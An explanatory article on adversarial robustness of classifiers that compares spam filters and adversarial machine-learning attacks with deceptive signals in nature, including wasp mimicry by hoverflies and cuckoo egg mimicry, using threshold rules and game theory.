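# Adversarial robustness of classifiers against deceptive inputs, in machines and in nature

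## What a deceptive input is and how a detector decides

A classifier is anything, living or engineered, that assigns an input to a class and acts on the result. A mail filter and a bird that avoids striped insects are both classifiers. "Detector" means the same thing, but is the more natural word when one of the classes is a danger. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving right answers when its inputs come from a sender that benefits from wrong ones. A deceptive input is one that such a sender has shaped, whether or not it intended to deceive. For example, a fly can look like a wasp because its ancestors with a closer resemblance left more offspring.

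Biologists and computer scientists began studying deceptive inputs separately. According to *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (Casey, Massey and Mishra, 2020), the first kind of mimicry to be formally described was Batesian mimicry, in which predators wrongly avoid a harmless species because it resembles a toxic one. In computing, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli) dates the field to 2004, when researchers tricked spam filters by changing a few words. That was ten years before the better-known discovery that imperceptible changes to an image can fool a neural network.

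### Score, threshold and two ways to be wrong

A household smoke detector measures the smoke in the air. This measurement is its score, the number a classifier computes from an input. The alarm sounds when the score passes a fixed value, called the threshold. Burnt toast can cause a false alarm by pushing the score over the threshold when there is no fire. A smouldering cable may give off too little smoke to reach the threshold, which is called a miss.

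Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A more sensitive setting catches the cable but also goes off more often for toast. To reduce both errors at once, the manufacturer needs a score that better separates fires from toast. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the device to explain why bodies so often overreact. Anxiety, cough and fever do little harm compared with the catastrophes they guard against, so a well-adjusted body will produce many of these responses when there is no threat.

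### The optimal threshold

How many false alarms are worth putting up with? Let p be the share of inputs that are harmful, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, each counted as the extra cost over the right decision. Now take all the inputs that look a certain way, x. Among all inputs, the fraction that are harmful and look like x is p · P(x | harmful), and the fraction that are harmless and look like x is (1 − p) · P(x | harmless). Letting every x through costs p · P(x | harmful) · C_miss. Flagging every x costs (1 − p) · P(x | harmless) · C_FA. Flagging is the cheaper policy when the first cost is larger than the second, and dividing through gives the rule:

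P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless) > (1 − p) · C_FA / (p · C_miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common x is among harmful inputs than among harmless ones. It is the ideal score, and any score that increases with it works equally well. The right side is the threshold, which depends only on the costs and on how common harmful inputs are.

The same rule appears in different notation across fields. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, write it for a foraging animal, where C_FA is what the animal loses by running from nothing and C_miss is what it loses by continuing to eat in front of a predator. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, derive a version based on probability for health authorities deciding whether to intervene. The authorities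 act once the probability that action is needed, given the evidence so far, reaches a level that depends only on the losses from right and wrong decisions. If right decisions carry no loss, that level is C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss). The probability already takes the share p into account.

Nesse's own example is a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and failing to flee from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of flights will be false alarms. Strictly, that figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, since a louder noise is more likely to be a lion, but false alarms will still be common.

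For a mail filter, we can set p to 0.45, since the security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 as spam, by its own telemetry. How many missed spams equal one lost good message depends on what the filter does with the mail it blocks. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues set this ratio at 999 if the filter deletes the message. If the filter returns it and asks the sender to try a private address, 9 seemed reasonable to them, or 1 if the recipient does not mind giving senders that trouble. With a ratio of 9, the threshold is (0.55 × 9) / (0.45 × 1) = 11.

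Suppose a phrase occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of good mail. Its likelihood ratio is 20, which is above the threshold of 11, so the filter should block a message containing it. If the filter deletes blocked mail, the threshold rises to about 1,220 and the message should go through. The threshold also depends on p. Spam made up only 16.6% of the messages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues used. At that proportion, the middle cost ratio gives a threshold of 45, so the phrase is no longer enough to block a message.

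In tests by Androutsopoulos and colleagues, when both kinds of error counted equally, the best version of the filter caught 83% of the spam, and 99.5% of what it blocked was spam. When blocking a good message counted as 999 times worse than letting spam through, the best versions caught about 63% and blocked no good mail. The collection held 481 spam messages, so blocking even one good message would have made a filter score worse than no filter at all. They concluded that a filter which deletes mail on this basis was not safe enough to use.

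The formula assumes that each decision stands alone. Trimmer and colleagues simulated an animal that loses one unit of energy per time step, gains two if it forages, and dies if it runs out or if it forages while a predator is about. It must build up ten units to reproduce. The formula with fixed costs implies that more predators should make the animal flee more readily. But in the simulation, the best threshold rose as the chance of danger went from 5% to 20%, so the animal fled less readily. Fleeing uses up energy, which the animal must then replace by foraging under the same danger, and when predators are common it cannot flee every time and still keep up its energy. When Trimmer and colleagues added a fixed risk of death from other causes, the threshold first fell and then rose. The costs in the formula can therefore depend on p. This complication mostly does not apply to a mail filter,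 because blocking one message does not change the costs of the next decision.

### Mimics, feints and adversarial perturbations

Everything so far also applies to inputs whose source has no stake in the detector's decision, such as toast that sets off a smoke alarm. A sender that does have a stake can deceive a detector in several ways.

A mimic is a deceptive input from one class that copies the appearance of another. Kaspersky describes attackers who pasted fake forwarded emails into messages to company staff, so that a fraudulent request looked like part of an ordinary business thread. The copies lacked some of the hidden headers that real forwarded mail carries, but this matters only if the recipient or the filter checks headers, because a mimic only has to match the features that enter the score. These attackers wanted the detector to miss a real threat, whereas a harmless fly in wasp's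 colours benefits from a false alarm. In the fly's case, the bird is the detector and the wasp is the model species (biologists just say "model", which has another meaning in mathematics and machine learning). Casey and colleagues also represent the bird by a score and a threshold. The score is the distance between an insect's markings and a reference pattern, and the bird avoids every insect closer than a set radius. Each extra mimic makes the pattern more common among harmless insects, which lowers the pattern's likelihood ratio and makes the disguise less useful.

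A feint is a false signal meant to provoke a response that the sender can exploit. In football, a player leans left, the defender shifts to cover, and the player goes right. The word was originally military. *JP 3-13.4*, the US armed forces' manual on deception, defines a feint as an attack that makes contact with the enemy in order to mislead them about where or when the main attack will come. It calls a show of force without contact a "demonstration". By the manual's standard, a deception succeeds only if the target acts on it, so belief alone is not enough. The fly's disguise also works by false alarm, but the fly benefits from being left alone, whereas the footballer benefits from the defender shifting the wrong way.

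*Brain regions concerned with the identification of deceptive soccer moves* measured how well players tell deceptive moves from honest ones, using d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two classes on the viewer's internal score, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the viewer is guessing. Players reached 0.59 when the view of the move was cut off early and 1.46 when it was cut off late. Waiting therefore improves detection, but it gives a defender less time to respond.

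The last kind is the adversarial perturbation, a change to an input that is limited in size and chosen to alter the classifier's answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, cites altered stop signs that computer vision systems took for speed limit signs. Unlike a mimic, which resembles the thing it copies, such a sign need not look like a speed limit sign to people. For images, the limit is usually a cap on how much the pixel values may change. For a malicious program, the limit is that it must still run and do its damage, and for spam, that a person must still be able to read the offer.

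"Feint" is not a standard term in machine learning. "Decoy" is the usual word for something planted to draw a response, and "evasion" covers changes to an input that get it past a trained classifier. Vassilev and colleagues' index of attacks has entries for evasion but none for feints. The distinction is still worth keeping because a feint does harm by causing a false alarm, and a defender who thinks only of evasion will worry about misses instead.

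### Why noise is easier than an opponent

Random noise also pushes inputs across the threshold, and detectors handle it reasonably well. Unlike a deceiver, noise does not respond to the detector. If the owner of a smoke alarm changes its threshold, toast produces the same smoke as before, so the owner can work out the new error rates in advance.

Deliberate changes to harmful inputs can cause a detector to miss more of them than random changes of similar size. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and those of harmful inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, the detector misses 16% of harmful inputs. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the harmful scores increases misses only to 24%, because some of the noise raises scores. If the senders instead lower every harmful score by 1, misses rise to 50%,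 because the typical change is about as large but always in the same direction. The detector's owner could lower the threshold to 0 to catch more harmful inputs, but the detector would then flag half of all harmless ones, and the senders may well be able to lower their scores again.

For the same reason, accuracy on past data is a poor guide once the sender adapts. The likelihood ratio describes how senders behaved when the data was collected. Kaspersky reports that spammers used OpenAI's team-invitation feature to send their messages from genuine OpenAI addresses. Any filter that had learned to trust those addresses had learned a real pattern, but the pattern stopped being reliable once spammers noticed it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) points out that standard classification tools often perform poorly in attack detection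 for this reason. But in its analysis, the attacker has to trade off adapting to the classifier against keeping the attack effective, since a spam message so well disguised that nobody can find the link earns the spammer nothing.

Biggio and Roli illustrate the danger with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its accuracy falls faster as attacks grow stronger, until the other overtakes it. Someone who tested both only on old data would choose the first, even though it does worse under strong attacks. Biggio and Roli recommend simulating attacks before deployment, starting with the worst case, an adaptive attacker who knows the defence in use and designs the input to defeat it. Robust accuracy is a classifier's accuracy under the strongest perturbation tried within a stated limit, so it may be overestimated if testers missed a more effective attack.

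### Who moves first

When each side's best choice depends on the other's, the threshold formula is not enough, because the opponent's choices partly determine the likelihoods in it. Game theory provides the terms needed to describe this situation.

Suppose a filter has time to check either the attachment or the link in each message, but not both. An attacker hides something harmful in one of them, and the filter always catches it if it checks that one. If a harmful attachment gets through, the owner loses 2 and the attacker gains 2. For a harmful link, both figures are 1.

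A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. In this game, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the filter always checks attachments, the attacker does better with links, but then the filter should check links, and the attacker should go back to attachments. The equilibrium requires mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the filter checks attachments two times in three and links otherwise. A bad attachment then earns the attacker 2 × 1/3 on average and a bad link earns 1 × 2/3, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. If the attacker uses attachments one time in three, the owner's average loss is the same whichever type the filter checks. These two mixed strategies form the equilibrium, and the owner loses an average of 2/3 per attack.

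In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds knowing that choice. If the owner has to publish a fixed rule, the best one is "always check attachments". Attackers read it and use links, so the owner loses 1 per attack instead of 2/3. If the owner publishes only the odds, the loss here stays at 2/3, because an attacker who knows that the filter checks attachments two times in three still can't do better, provided that the individual draws stay secret. If the attacker has to commit first and the owner sees the choice, the filter checks the right place and the loss is 0.

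Research on machine learning uses all three orders of play. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) compares them for neural networks: the classifier leads and the attacker responds, the attacker leads and the classifier responds, or each chooses without knowing the other's choice. It proves that both sequential games have an equilibrium. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) similarly divides work on prediction into Stackelberg and simultaneous games. In the Stackelberg version, the attacker sees the finished classifier, so the designer has to solve one optimisation problem inside another, minimising the loss that remains after the attacker's best reply. In the simultaneous version, the main concern is whether an equilibrium exists and whether it is unique. If there are several, the designer cannot tell which one the attacker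 has in mind.

It is not always obvious whether a real detector's designer moves before the attacker or at the same time. A university that publishes its admission criteria moves first. Keeping a mail filter's threshold secret may not make the play simultaneous, because an attacker who can send test messages and see which ones arrive can train a substitute classifier on the results and design attacks against it, as Biggio and Roli describe. With enough test messages, the secret rule is not much better protected than a published one.

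## Wasps and their harmless mimics: why a poor copy can be enough

Many hoverflies are striped black and yellow like wasps but cannot sting. This is Batesian mimicry, named after Henry Walter Bates, who described it in 1862 while writing about Amazonian butterflies. In *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, Chittka and Osorio (2007) recount an early proof that such a resemblance protects the mimic. In 1935, Mostler offered wasps, bees and their mimics to laboratory-reared birds of several species. Inexperienced birds attacked them all, but after meeting a wasp they refused both wasps and fairly crude copies of them.

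Mimicry of wasps involves three parties: a predator (the bird), a mimic (the fly) and a model species (the wasp). The bird makes a miss when it bites a wasp and a false alarm when it leaves a fly alone. The fly benefits from false alarms. The wasp suffers when birds eat flies, because a bird that has eaten several striped flies is more willing to try a striped wasp. Selection therefore pushes flies to look more like wasps, wasps to look less like flies, and birds to tell the two apart. Cuckoos and their hosts are in a similar arms race over the appearance of eggs.

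Many common hoverflies are poor mimics of wasps, with the wrong body shape, the wrong antennae and stripes that match no particular wasp. According to Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry*, poor mimics often outnumber both the good mimics and the species they copy. This is puzzling because, if birds eat the worst copies first, selection should remove poor mimics and the survivors should look more like wasps with each generation.

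### The bird's threshold

Suppose a bird gives each insect a single score for how unlike a typical wasp it looks. Wasps' scores follow a bell curve around 0 and flies' scores follow one around d, both with a standard deviation of 1. This spread includes real differences between insects and the bird's errors in seeing them. The distance d is the d′ used earlier to measure how well footballers spot a feint.

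Let a sting cost c, let a fly be worth b, and let the two insects be equally common. By the threshold rule, the bird should attack when a score is more than c/b times as common among flies as among wasps. For these two curves, that ratio at score x is e^(dx − d²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

x > d/2 + ln(c/b)/d

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second moves the threshold towards the flies as stings become more costly, and it moves it further when d is small, because the score then tells the bird less. These are the shares of flies that the bird attacks:

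| Distance d from fly to wasp | Sting costs as much as a fly is worth (c/b = 1) | Sting costs ten times as much (c/b = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 77% |
| 2 | 84% | 44% |
| 1 | 69% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | under 0.1% |

At d = 2, a bird could sort 84% of insects correctly by setting its cutoff halfway between the two curves. But when stings do serious harm, the bird does better to leave more than half of the flies alone, even though it could usually recognise them. This partly explains why a poor copy can be enough.

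The right-hand column also shows where further accuracy stops helping much. A fly lineage that improves from d = 2 to d = 1 avoids 40 attacks in every 100 encounters, but improving again to 0.5 prevents at most 4 more. When stings do little harm, the same two steps prevent 15 and 9. More harmful stings therefore make accuracy matter more for crude mimics and hardly at all for those that are already fairly close. Biologists call this weaker pressure on close mimics relaxed selection. A small fly can benefit in the same way because only the ratio of c to b matters, and a poor meal has a low b.

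### Protection weakens as mimics become common

If there are m flies for every wasp, c/b becomes c/(b·m) in the same derivation. When d = 2 and a sting harms the bird ten times as much as eating a fly benefits it, the bird attacks 10% of flies if there is one fly for every ten wasps, 44% if the numbers are equal, and 84% if there are ten flies per wasp. In the last case, the larger number of flies exactly offsets the greater harm of a sting, so c/(b·m) = 1.

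Under negative frequency dependence, a type does worse as it becomes more common. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a review, notes that this can leave one species with both mimetic and non-mimetic forms if the two become equally successful before the mimics have taken over the whole population.

*Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* reports a field test with artificial butterflies that copied a probably distasteful model species and its imperfect mimic. In Ecuador, where the model is much more common than the mimic, predators spared both equally. In Costa Rica, where the two are about equally common, predators attacked the copies of the mimic more readily. Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig examined the extreme case, where the model is absent, in *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their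 model*. Wild predators avoided plasticine replicas of harmless ringed snakes only in areas where venomous coral snakes live.

Protection may depend on more than the ratio of mimics to the model species. In the simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, it depended on the absolute number of the model species, and extra mimics often did that species no harm. Many experiments had kept the total number of prey fixed, so every added mimic displaced a member of the model species. The butterfly comparison can't separate the effects of ratio and absolute number either, because a place where the model species is relatively common may also have more of it in total.

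### Testing predators with printed insects

Experiments with real insects can only test mimics that exist, so Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) made artificial ones for *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They photographed real flies and wasps from 36 angles, built digital versions, and morphed one into the other so that shape, colour, pattern and size changed together. They then printed the results in coloured plastic. A 50% print is halfway between a given fly and the common wasp. The starting flies were one that does not look like a wasp, a middling hoverfly mimic and a good hoverfly mimic. To human eyes, the best prints looked much more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does.

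The first predators were wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge, which learned to flip the lids off small dishes to reach a mealworm. For three weeks, dishes held a mealworm if the lid had a printed fly and were empty if it had a printed wasp. The birds began with no preference, but by the end 88% of the first 15 dishes they opened had flies on their lids. Taylor and colleagues then set out 49 dishes at a time, 17 with wasps and the rest with flies and mimics, and put food in every dish. The later the birds opened a type of dish, the better protected that type was.

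After about ten days, the birds were opening every type of mimic before the wasps. Prints at 75% were better protected than those at 50% or below, but less protected than the wasps, so for these birds greater accuracy kept increasing protection as far as the test could measure. The analysis covered 3,071 presentations. In a separate test with dead insects, birds trained on prints also preferred real flies to real wasps.

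The task was easy because nothing moved and the birds could compare dishes side by side. A mistake meant opening an empty dish, which wasted only a little time. In the formula, d was large and c was close to zero, so the birds had strong reason to attack even the best mimics. The experiment shows that great tits can see the differences, but not how they would behave if a wrong choice meant a sting. Taylor and colleagues suggest that birds which avoid crude mimics probably do so because they lack motivation rather than ability.

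To find out which traits mattered, the researchers trained 30 young chicks and varied shape, colour, pattern and size separately, in 31 combinations. The chicks opened every dish, so the researchers measured how long they hesitated. The median delay before pecking was 0.86 seconds at a fly dish and 1.28 seconds at a wasp dish. A real fly might escape in that extra fraction of a second. Wasp-like colour was most clearly linked to a longer delay. Size came next, although the printed fly and wasp differed by only 2 millimetres in length. Shape and pattern had weaker effects. An earlier experiment with blue tits, summarised in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, also found that colour mattered more than pattern or shape.

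Selection for accuracy levelled off only with the invertebrate predators. The experimenters punished these predators by prodding them with a wasp print on a metal rod. Praying mantises attacked every print but took longer to attack wasp-like ones. Their delay rose sharply between 25% and 50% wasp and then levelled off. Jumping spiders treated a print like a wasp only from 75% upwards. Crab spiders seemed to distinguish little between prints from 50% upwards, though their results were less clear.

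These plateaus are based on much less data than the great tit results. The mantises saw 40 presentations in all, the jumping spiders 57 and the crab spiders 50, so a modest difference between a half-wasp and a full wasp could have gone unnoticed. The evidence for the steep rise among the mantises is stronger than the evidence for the plateau after it.

### Making mistakes hurt

Taylor and colleagues varied the mimic and kept the penalty for a mistake low, whereas Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, varied the penalty and used people as the predators. Thirty staff and students at the University of Lincoln played a computer game with small rectangles made of blue and yellow pixels. In rectangles representing the model species, each pixel had a 50% chance of being blue. In the mimics, that chance ranged from 20% to 80%, so some were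 nearly perfect and others were obviously too blue or too yellow.

Each player saw 30 rectangles, one at a time, and chose to attack or skip each one. Players earned a point for attacking a mimic, but lost a point if they attacked a rectangle that represented the model species. This mistake also set off a wristband. For some players, chosen at random, it gave a mild electric shock, like the static from a car door. For the rest, it only vibrated. The points were the same for everyone, so the groups differed only in how unpleasant the mistake was.

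Players in the shock group spared cruder mimics than players in the vibration group did. Among the mimics that escaped attack, the share of blue pixels was on average 0.056 further from one half in the shock group. For comparison, the crudest mimics were about 0.30 from one half. The type of penalty had a statistically significant effect on how avoidance fell with distance from one half (P = 0.016). Players facing a shock also took longer to attack rectangles that looked like the model species. Contrary to prediction, the model species did not clearly survive better when attacking it brought a shock. Players avoided it 93.3% of the time overall, with no significant difference between the groups, perhaps because there was little room for improvement.

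The threshold formula implies a shift in this direction. Pike and Burman also conclude that imperfect mimics became as fit as perfect ones. Their main result does not establish this, since a curve can move outwards without having a flat top. A game with 30 people is also weak evidence of the size of the effect in birds.

### Which explanation fits best

The first alternative to relaxed selection is that the copies look poor only to humans, who are bad judges of what predators see. Even specialists disagree about particular species. Chittka and Osorio show the hoverfly *Helophilus pendulus* as an imperfect mimic whose stripes run the wrong way, while Baker and colleagues cite work that rates it as accurate when seen from above. Baker and colleagues asked 146 people to identify insects photographed from nine angles. People confused one bee mimic with a real bee at rates from 20% to 40%, depending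 on the angle, but for a close relative the angle made little difference. Viewing angle may therefore explain why some mimics look poor.

Human judgement is, however, a reasonable guide to how birds see mimics. Szabó, Váňová and colleagues (2025), in *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, trained great tits to avoid photographs of ants and then showed them spiders that mimic ants. The birds and people ranked the mimics in roughly the same order. Birds that had learned about both black and black-and-red ants also avoided a spider with ant colours but a poor ant shape, which fits the chicks' attention to colour. Taylor and colleagues' great tits could tell even the best prints from wasps, so crude hoverflies cannot owe their survival to looking perfect to birds. That explanation works better for mantises and crab spiders, which may take an insect for a wasp even when people see only a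 partial resemblance.

A second possibility is that constraints keep mimics from improving. A fly may be unable to grow a wasp's antennae, or a better disguise may harm it in another way. For example, dark and light markings also affect how an insect warms up. *Competition and the evolution of imperfect mimicry* (Pfennig and Kikuchi, 2012) suggests that species which look alike and live together may also compete for food or mates, so that a mimic gains by staying somewhat different. Body plan alone can't explain poor mimicry in hoverflies, because some hoverfly species are close to perfect mimics. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* (McLean and Herberstein, 2021) tested for one kind of trade-off in Australian ant mimics. If walking like an ant made an ant-like shape harder to achieve or less necessary, species good at one should be worse at the other. The study found no such pattern, but it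 had both measurements for only 15 species, and other constraints remain largely untested.

The third rival explanation is that a mimic resembles several model species at once and so matches none of them exactly. Taylor and colleagues tested this on wild birds with a series of prints that ran from the common wasp to a solitary wasp and extended past both. If the explanation were right, a print halfway between the two wasps should have been better protected than one equally far from the common wasp in the other direction. Over 5,987 presentations, protection depended on the distance to the nearest wasp, and prints between the two got no extra protection. All the birds came from one population, so the test does not cover predators that have each learned about a different wasp.

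Having several model species can still help a mimic simply by giving it more insects to resemble. Penney and colleagues had found that small hoverflies were poorer mimics, possibly because birds bother less with small prey. Wilson, Jahner and colleagues (2013), in *Ecological and Evolutionary Processes Drive the Origin and Maintenance of Imperfect Mimicry*, repeated the study with the same photographs of 38 hoverflies and three model species, and size again predicted people's ratings. They then compared ten hoverflies with ten stinging insects from the same region, Nevada. The link with size disappeared, and all the flies scored well. Some apparently poor mimics may therefore have been compared with the wrong insect. But each fly was scored on its best match, and the best of ten scores tends to be higher than the best of three even if the fly doesn't mimic any of the added insects.

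The distribution of mimics also only loosely matches that of the particular species they resemble. *Do Mimic Hoverflies Spatially Match Their Bumblebee Models?* (Umeh, Sydenham and Patten, 2026) mapped three colour forms of one hoverfly species in Norway, each of which resembles a different group of bumblebees. Two forms tended to live where bumblebees in general do well. Both were most strongly associated with the same red-tailed group, which only one of them resembles. This could be because predators avoid anything that looks like a bumblebee, or because the hoverflies and bumblebees prefer the same climate.

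The evidence favours relaxed selection, to a degree that depends on the predator. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, cruder mimics never did better than accurate ones, although some rival explanations require that they do. Over some ranges of accuracy, closer resemblance seemed to bring no further benefit, at least with mantises and spiders. Pike and Burman's players tolerated cruder copies when mistakes were penalised, even though they could see the differences.

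The way predators learn also helps poor mimics, because a predator that avoids an insect never discovers that it was harmless. McLean and Herberstein trained a statistical classifier on the paths of walking insects and spiders. When the training data included ants, mimics and other animals, it correctly classified 74% of the mimics as prey. When the mimics were left out, as for a predator that never risks trying one, it classified 56% correctly. Leaving them out also reduced the share of ants mistaken for prey from 47% to 3%, so for a predator that fears ants, not knowing about mimics can be safer. In a simulation of predators that learned as they fed, the predators attacked mimics in over 70% of encounters when mimics made up a third of all prey, and in 58% when they made up a twentieth. Rarity thus protects a mimic by limiting what predators learn about it, as well as by lowering the odds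 that an animal that looks like a mimic is harmless.

The evidence from birds that harsher penalties protect mimics is weak. Pike and Burman describe an earlier experiment in which great tits met artificial prey of two levels of bitterness. More bitterness seemed to protect the mimics better, but the effect was not statistically significant. A study of salamanders found no link between how toxic the model species was and how closely the mimics matched it. Bitterness may be too mild a punishment compared with a sting. The printed insects would allow a sharper test if choosing a wasp carried a real penalty, but Taylor and colleagues judged harsher penalties too difficult to impose for ethical and practical reasons.

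## Cuckoo eggs: defence by making the original harder to copy

Birds learn to avoid wasps partly because wasps look alike. A wasp with unusual markings would probably be attacked more, so wasps can't easily escape their mimics by each looking different. But only the owner needs to recognise her eggs, so each female's eggs can look different from every other female's. A cuckoo egg that matches one female's eggs will then not match her neighbour's.

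Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in the nests of other species, called hosts, and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the common cuckoo does this. The female arrives in the late afternoon, while the host is still laying her clutch. She removes one host egg, lays her own in its place, and leaves within ten seconds. Her egg hatches first, and the chick, a few hours old and still blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks. Each female cuckoo tends to favour one host species, and her eggs match that species' eggs more or less closely. Europe has at least fifteen such egg types.

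The host here is both the detector and the model species, and the cuckoo's egg is the mimic. If the host accepts a cuckoo egg, that is a miss, and she loses the whole brood. If she throws out one of her own eggs, that is a false alarm, and she destroys her own offspring, whereas a bird that wrongly spares a fly loses only a meal.

### When rejecting an egg pays

Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996), in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism*, worked out the costs for the reed warbler, a common host in Britain. The payoffs, which Davies sets out, are the average numbers of the warbler's own eggs left to hatch:

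| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Warbler accepts all eggs | 4 | 0 |
| Warbler tries to reject one | 3.64 | 1.75 |

The bottom row allows for mistakes. When the cuckoo's egg is a good copy, the warbler picks the wrong egg in 30% of rejections, and the cuckoo chick then destroys the rest. In the other 70%, she removes the right egg but cracks half an egg of her own on average, which leaves 2.5 of the three that the cuckoo had spared. The average number of surviving eggs is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. If there was no cuckoo egg, the calculation assumes that she still makes a mistake 30% of the time, and she loses 1.2 eggs per mistake.

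Let p be the chance that the nest contains a cuckoo egg. Rejecting pays when

p × 1.75 > (1 − p) × 0.3 × 1.2

The left side is the chance of parasitism, p, times the benefit of rejecting. The right side is the chance of a needless mistake times the resulting loss. This is the threshold rule for any detector, with benefits and losses measured in eggs. It favours rejection when p is above 17%, or 19% if the loss on the right is rounded to 0.4 eggs, which is the figure Davies reports.

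Cuckoos parasitise about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain. At the Cambridge researchers' fenland sites the rate was 22% in 1985 and 9% in 1986. Most of these rates are below the critical value, and the warblers did mostly accept: they kept 97% of well-matched artificial eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. When the researchers also placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected the artificial eggs in 56% of cases. Seeing a cuckoo does not make parasitism certain, because cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it. This may be why the warblers did not reject every time, though Davies notes that nobody knows how they estimate the risk.

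The critical rate of parasitism depends heavily on how often the warbler rejects the wrong egg. If she does so in a fraction e of rejections and the other numbers stay the same, rejecting an egg benefits her on average when p × 2.5 × (1 − e) > (1 − p) × 1.2 × e. The critical rate is 5% when e is 10% and 32% when e is 50%. A better copy therefore makes the host less able to find the cuckoo's egg and also gives her less reason to try. To counter both effects, the host needs eggs that are easier to tell from a copy.

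### How a signature works

A signature is a feature that stays the same within one individual but differs between individuals. More than a century ago, Charles Swynnerton studied egg rejection in south-eastern Africa and suggested that hosts would be harder to fool if different females laid different-looking eggs.

The defence combines consistency within a female's eggs and distinctiveness between females. A host female's eggs all look alike, so she can learn their appearance and treat even a small difference as suspicious without throwing out many of her own. Her eggs also look different from other females' eggs. A parasitic female can't match her eggs to each nest, because she too lays only one type. The African parasites described below don't seem to look for matching nests either. According to *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*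 (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021), they lay haphazardly among the nests of their host species.

Suppose a host species has ten distinguishable egg types in equal numbers, and a parasite lays a perfect copy of one of them in a nest chosen at random. Her egg has a one in ten chance of matching the host's eggs, and she can't improve on this by copying more accurately. Evolving all ten types wouldn't help the parasites either, because each egg would still have a one in ten chance of landing in a matching nest.

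Equal numbers of each egg type matter because parasites could exploit a more common one. If 40% of host females laid the same type, a parasite that copied it would match in 40% of nests. Parasites of that kind would multiply, females with the common type would lose more broods, and the type would become rarer. Ten equal shares are the mixed strategy that leaves parasites with no type better to copy than another. No single bird has to randomise, since each female lays one type for life and the mixture exists only across the population.

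A few simple features can produce many types if they combine freely. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the zitting cisticola, a small bird that the cuckoo finch parasitises in Zambia. Cisticola eggs are blue or white, and their markings are small speckles or large blotches, either pale or dark. Dark blotches don't occur, which leaves six of the eight possible combinations. The researchers swapped one egg in each nest for an egg from another cisticola. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that differed from their own in at least one feature, and accepted 35 of the 38 that were the same type.

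Overall, the cisticolas accepted 40% of the foreign eggs, while three other hosts of the cuckoo finch accepted about half. The 40% is probably too high, because the researchers had to use whatever eggs were available, and 42% of these happened to match. If the six types were equally common and the researchers had drawn eggs at random, cisticolas behaving the same way would have accepted about 17%.

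The cisticolas also threw out fewer of their own eggs than the other hosts, whose egg features mostly vary continuously. Dixit and colleagues present this as a challenge to the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. But eggs that come in distinct types are easier to tell apart, so both kinds of error can become less common at once.

### A near-perfect copy that usually fails

The hardest test of a signature is a parasite whose eggs are almost perfect copies. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes one in southern Zambia, where the African cuckoo lays in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. Cuckoo eggs cover the same range, and the researchers sometimes failed to notice one until it hatched.

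To measure the mimicry, the researchers recorded each egg's background colour with a spectrophotometer and converted the readings into the responses of colour-sensing cells in the eye of a peafowl, which has a similar kind of colour vision to a drongo. The average cuckoo egg and the average drongo egg differed by 0.12 of the smallest colour difference a bird should be able to see, and by 0.56 of the smallest brightness difference. The researchers also used photographs to measure the contrast, number, size and coverage of the markings. Only coverage differed clearly between the species, probably because blotched eggs were more common among the cuckoos.

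Lund and colleagues then gave five of these measurements to a statistical classifier. It correctly identified 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of analysis was more accurate for cuckoo finches and another of their hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia, correctly identifying 87.2% and 72.7% of their eggs.

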